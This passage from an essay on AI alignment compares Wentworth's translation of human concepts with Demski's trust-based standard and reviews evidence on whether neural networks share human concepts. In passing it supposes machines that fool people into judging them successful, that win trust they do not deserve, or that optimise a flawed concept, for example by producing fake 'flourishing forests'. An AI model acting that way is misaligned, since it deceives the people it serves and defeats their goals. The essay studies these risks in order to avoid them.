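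The post acknowledges that the proposal needs a limit on complexity, since otherwise a model could include any number of imaginary animals. Whether the proposal works depends on the limit, but the post doesn't say what it should be. A commenter added that the AI might find the right kind of behaviour in atoms or cells. The proposal also assumes that people care mainly about things they can easily interact with in daily life, with exceptions only for special philosophical reasons. This may be true of animals and chairs, but people can care about the stranger in Mumbai and the plaque on the spacecraft for ordinary reasons.

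### Translating depression

Even with a good dictionary, a translation of the person's concept may not be what the person wants. Demski's example is depression, which may be just a set of symptoms, like low mood and poor sleep, that keep one another going.

The statistician Brian Everitt was similarly suspicious of latent variables in general. In a 1984 passage reproduced in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), he complained that investigators name a factor and then treat it as something real. He regarded a factor such as verbal ability as only shorthand for the correlations between certain test results, though he accepted that it can be very useful.

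Demski asks us to imagine that people can't grasp the network of symptoms, while a machine models it in detail but has no variable for depression. The machine's better understanding ought to let it help people more effectively than they can help themselves. It shouldn't do this by convincing them that they have recovered, or by falling back on their cruder model.

Wentworth's approach is to translate "depression" into the function of the machine's variables that best corresponds to it, and then reduce that function. But suppose poor sleep accompanied the other symptoms in nearly every past case. "Depression is sleeping badly" would then be a very short translation that fits the records well, and a machine could act on it by handing out sleeping pills. A translation that also included mood would avoid this mistake, but the general problem would remain, because treatments can separate symptoms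 that have always occurred together, and past cases don't show which of them matter.

Demski has two objections to translation. First, there may be no good translation, in which case the machine should recognise this instead of just using the least bad one. Second, he sees no strong reason why the person being helped should want a translation. She wants the machine to keep track of the thing she cares about, and she can judge whether it does without sharing its concepts.

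He proposes instead that the machine use models that, according to the person's own beliefs, track what she cares about. He imagines a practising psychiatrist, well trained in philosophy, who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You would probably trust her to recognise depression more than you trust yourself. If you thought your own judgement was right 70% of the time and hers 95%, you would do better by your own standards to rely on her, even if you couldn't follow her theory. You would rely on her because you expect her judgement to agree with the truth. A machine that aimed to agree with your judgement could succeed by fooling you.

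If Everitt is right, there is no hidden fact about depression for the psychiatrist to get right, so it is hard to say what the 95% refers to. Demski accepts this and says it is then up to people to decide what would count as a more accurate model. This fits medical practice, in which doctors have revised many definitions of illness without patients feeling that the doctors were now talking about a different illness.

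The alternative also has a weakness, because it depends on the person's trust. We trust the psychiatrist because other people have checked her work against cases they could judge. A persuasive machine might win the same trust without deserving it. Demski points out that people can also examine how the machine was designed, including whether it is trying to fool them, but this helps only if they understand the design well enough.

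The two approaches are compatible in some respects. Wentworth accepts that nothing matches ghosts, and expects a good general method to report an error in such cases. Demski's standard is used to judge models rather than produce them, and a person might accept a translation as a model. The important difference is that Demski's standard doesn't favour a model just because it is simpler. If the walker is choosing between two translations of "flu", the standard favours the shorter one only if she has some reason to think that it matches what she dreads.

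### Do trained networks share human concepts?

How often these problems arise in practice depends on how much a machine's concepts differ from ours. Wentworth and Lorell think people's concepts largely match those of today's networks. They argue that because babies learn new words from a handful of examples, a baby must do nearly all the narrowing down of possible meanings before hearing the word. Researchers have also found what look like representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that different networks largely converge on similar representations.

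*Asking without Telling* (2020), an early study, supports a more qualified version of this. It examined two 2018 language models, BERT and ELMo, by training a classifier that first had to sort its inputs into categories of its own. The categories were stable, and some matched familiar distinctions, such as whether a name belongs to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, didn't appear in the standard human classification.

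Both models learned from human writing, so we would expect some shared concepts. The result is weaker evidence about a machine that learned mainly from sensors, or one that later developed better theories than any in its training data.

Correct answers are also weaker evidence of a shared concept than they seem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer understanding from a language model's success on a test designed for people only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. A student who answers a few well-chosen questions about a concept correctly has probably understood it, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and the questions can detect these. A language model that misunderstands concepts in other ways could answer all the questions correctly and still have a concept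 that no person would recognise.

Research from May 2026 found misunderstandings of this unfamiliar kind. The researchers asked models and people whether objects belonged to certain categories, including some that plainly didn't fit. Some models put words in categories such as vehicles and clothing, or counted things that weren't weapons as weapons. Models also classed several vegetables as fruit, which is less alarming because people disagree about cases such as tomatoes. The researchers showed that such differences could lead to harmful behaviour in later tasks.

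These findings are compatible with the evidence of convergence. A person's concept and a machine's can match on almost every case either has encountered and still differ greatly on a few unusual ones. The difference hardly matters in conversation, but Goodhart's law applies once the machine searches for the best way to satisfy its concept. If one of the unusual cases counts as a flourishing forest under the machine's concept and takes almost no resources to produce, the machine will produce that instead of growing real trees.

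Tests against human judgement can find such errors only where people have a settled opinion. The walker knows that an oak is a tree and a fence post isn't. She has probably never considered whether a wood would still flourish if its trees were engineered never to shed leaves, rot or feed an insect. A simpler definition of "tree" might answer that question, but she might want to think about it first.
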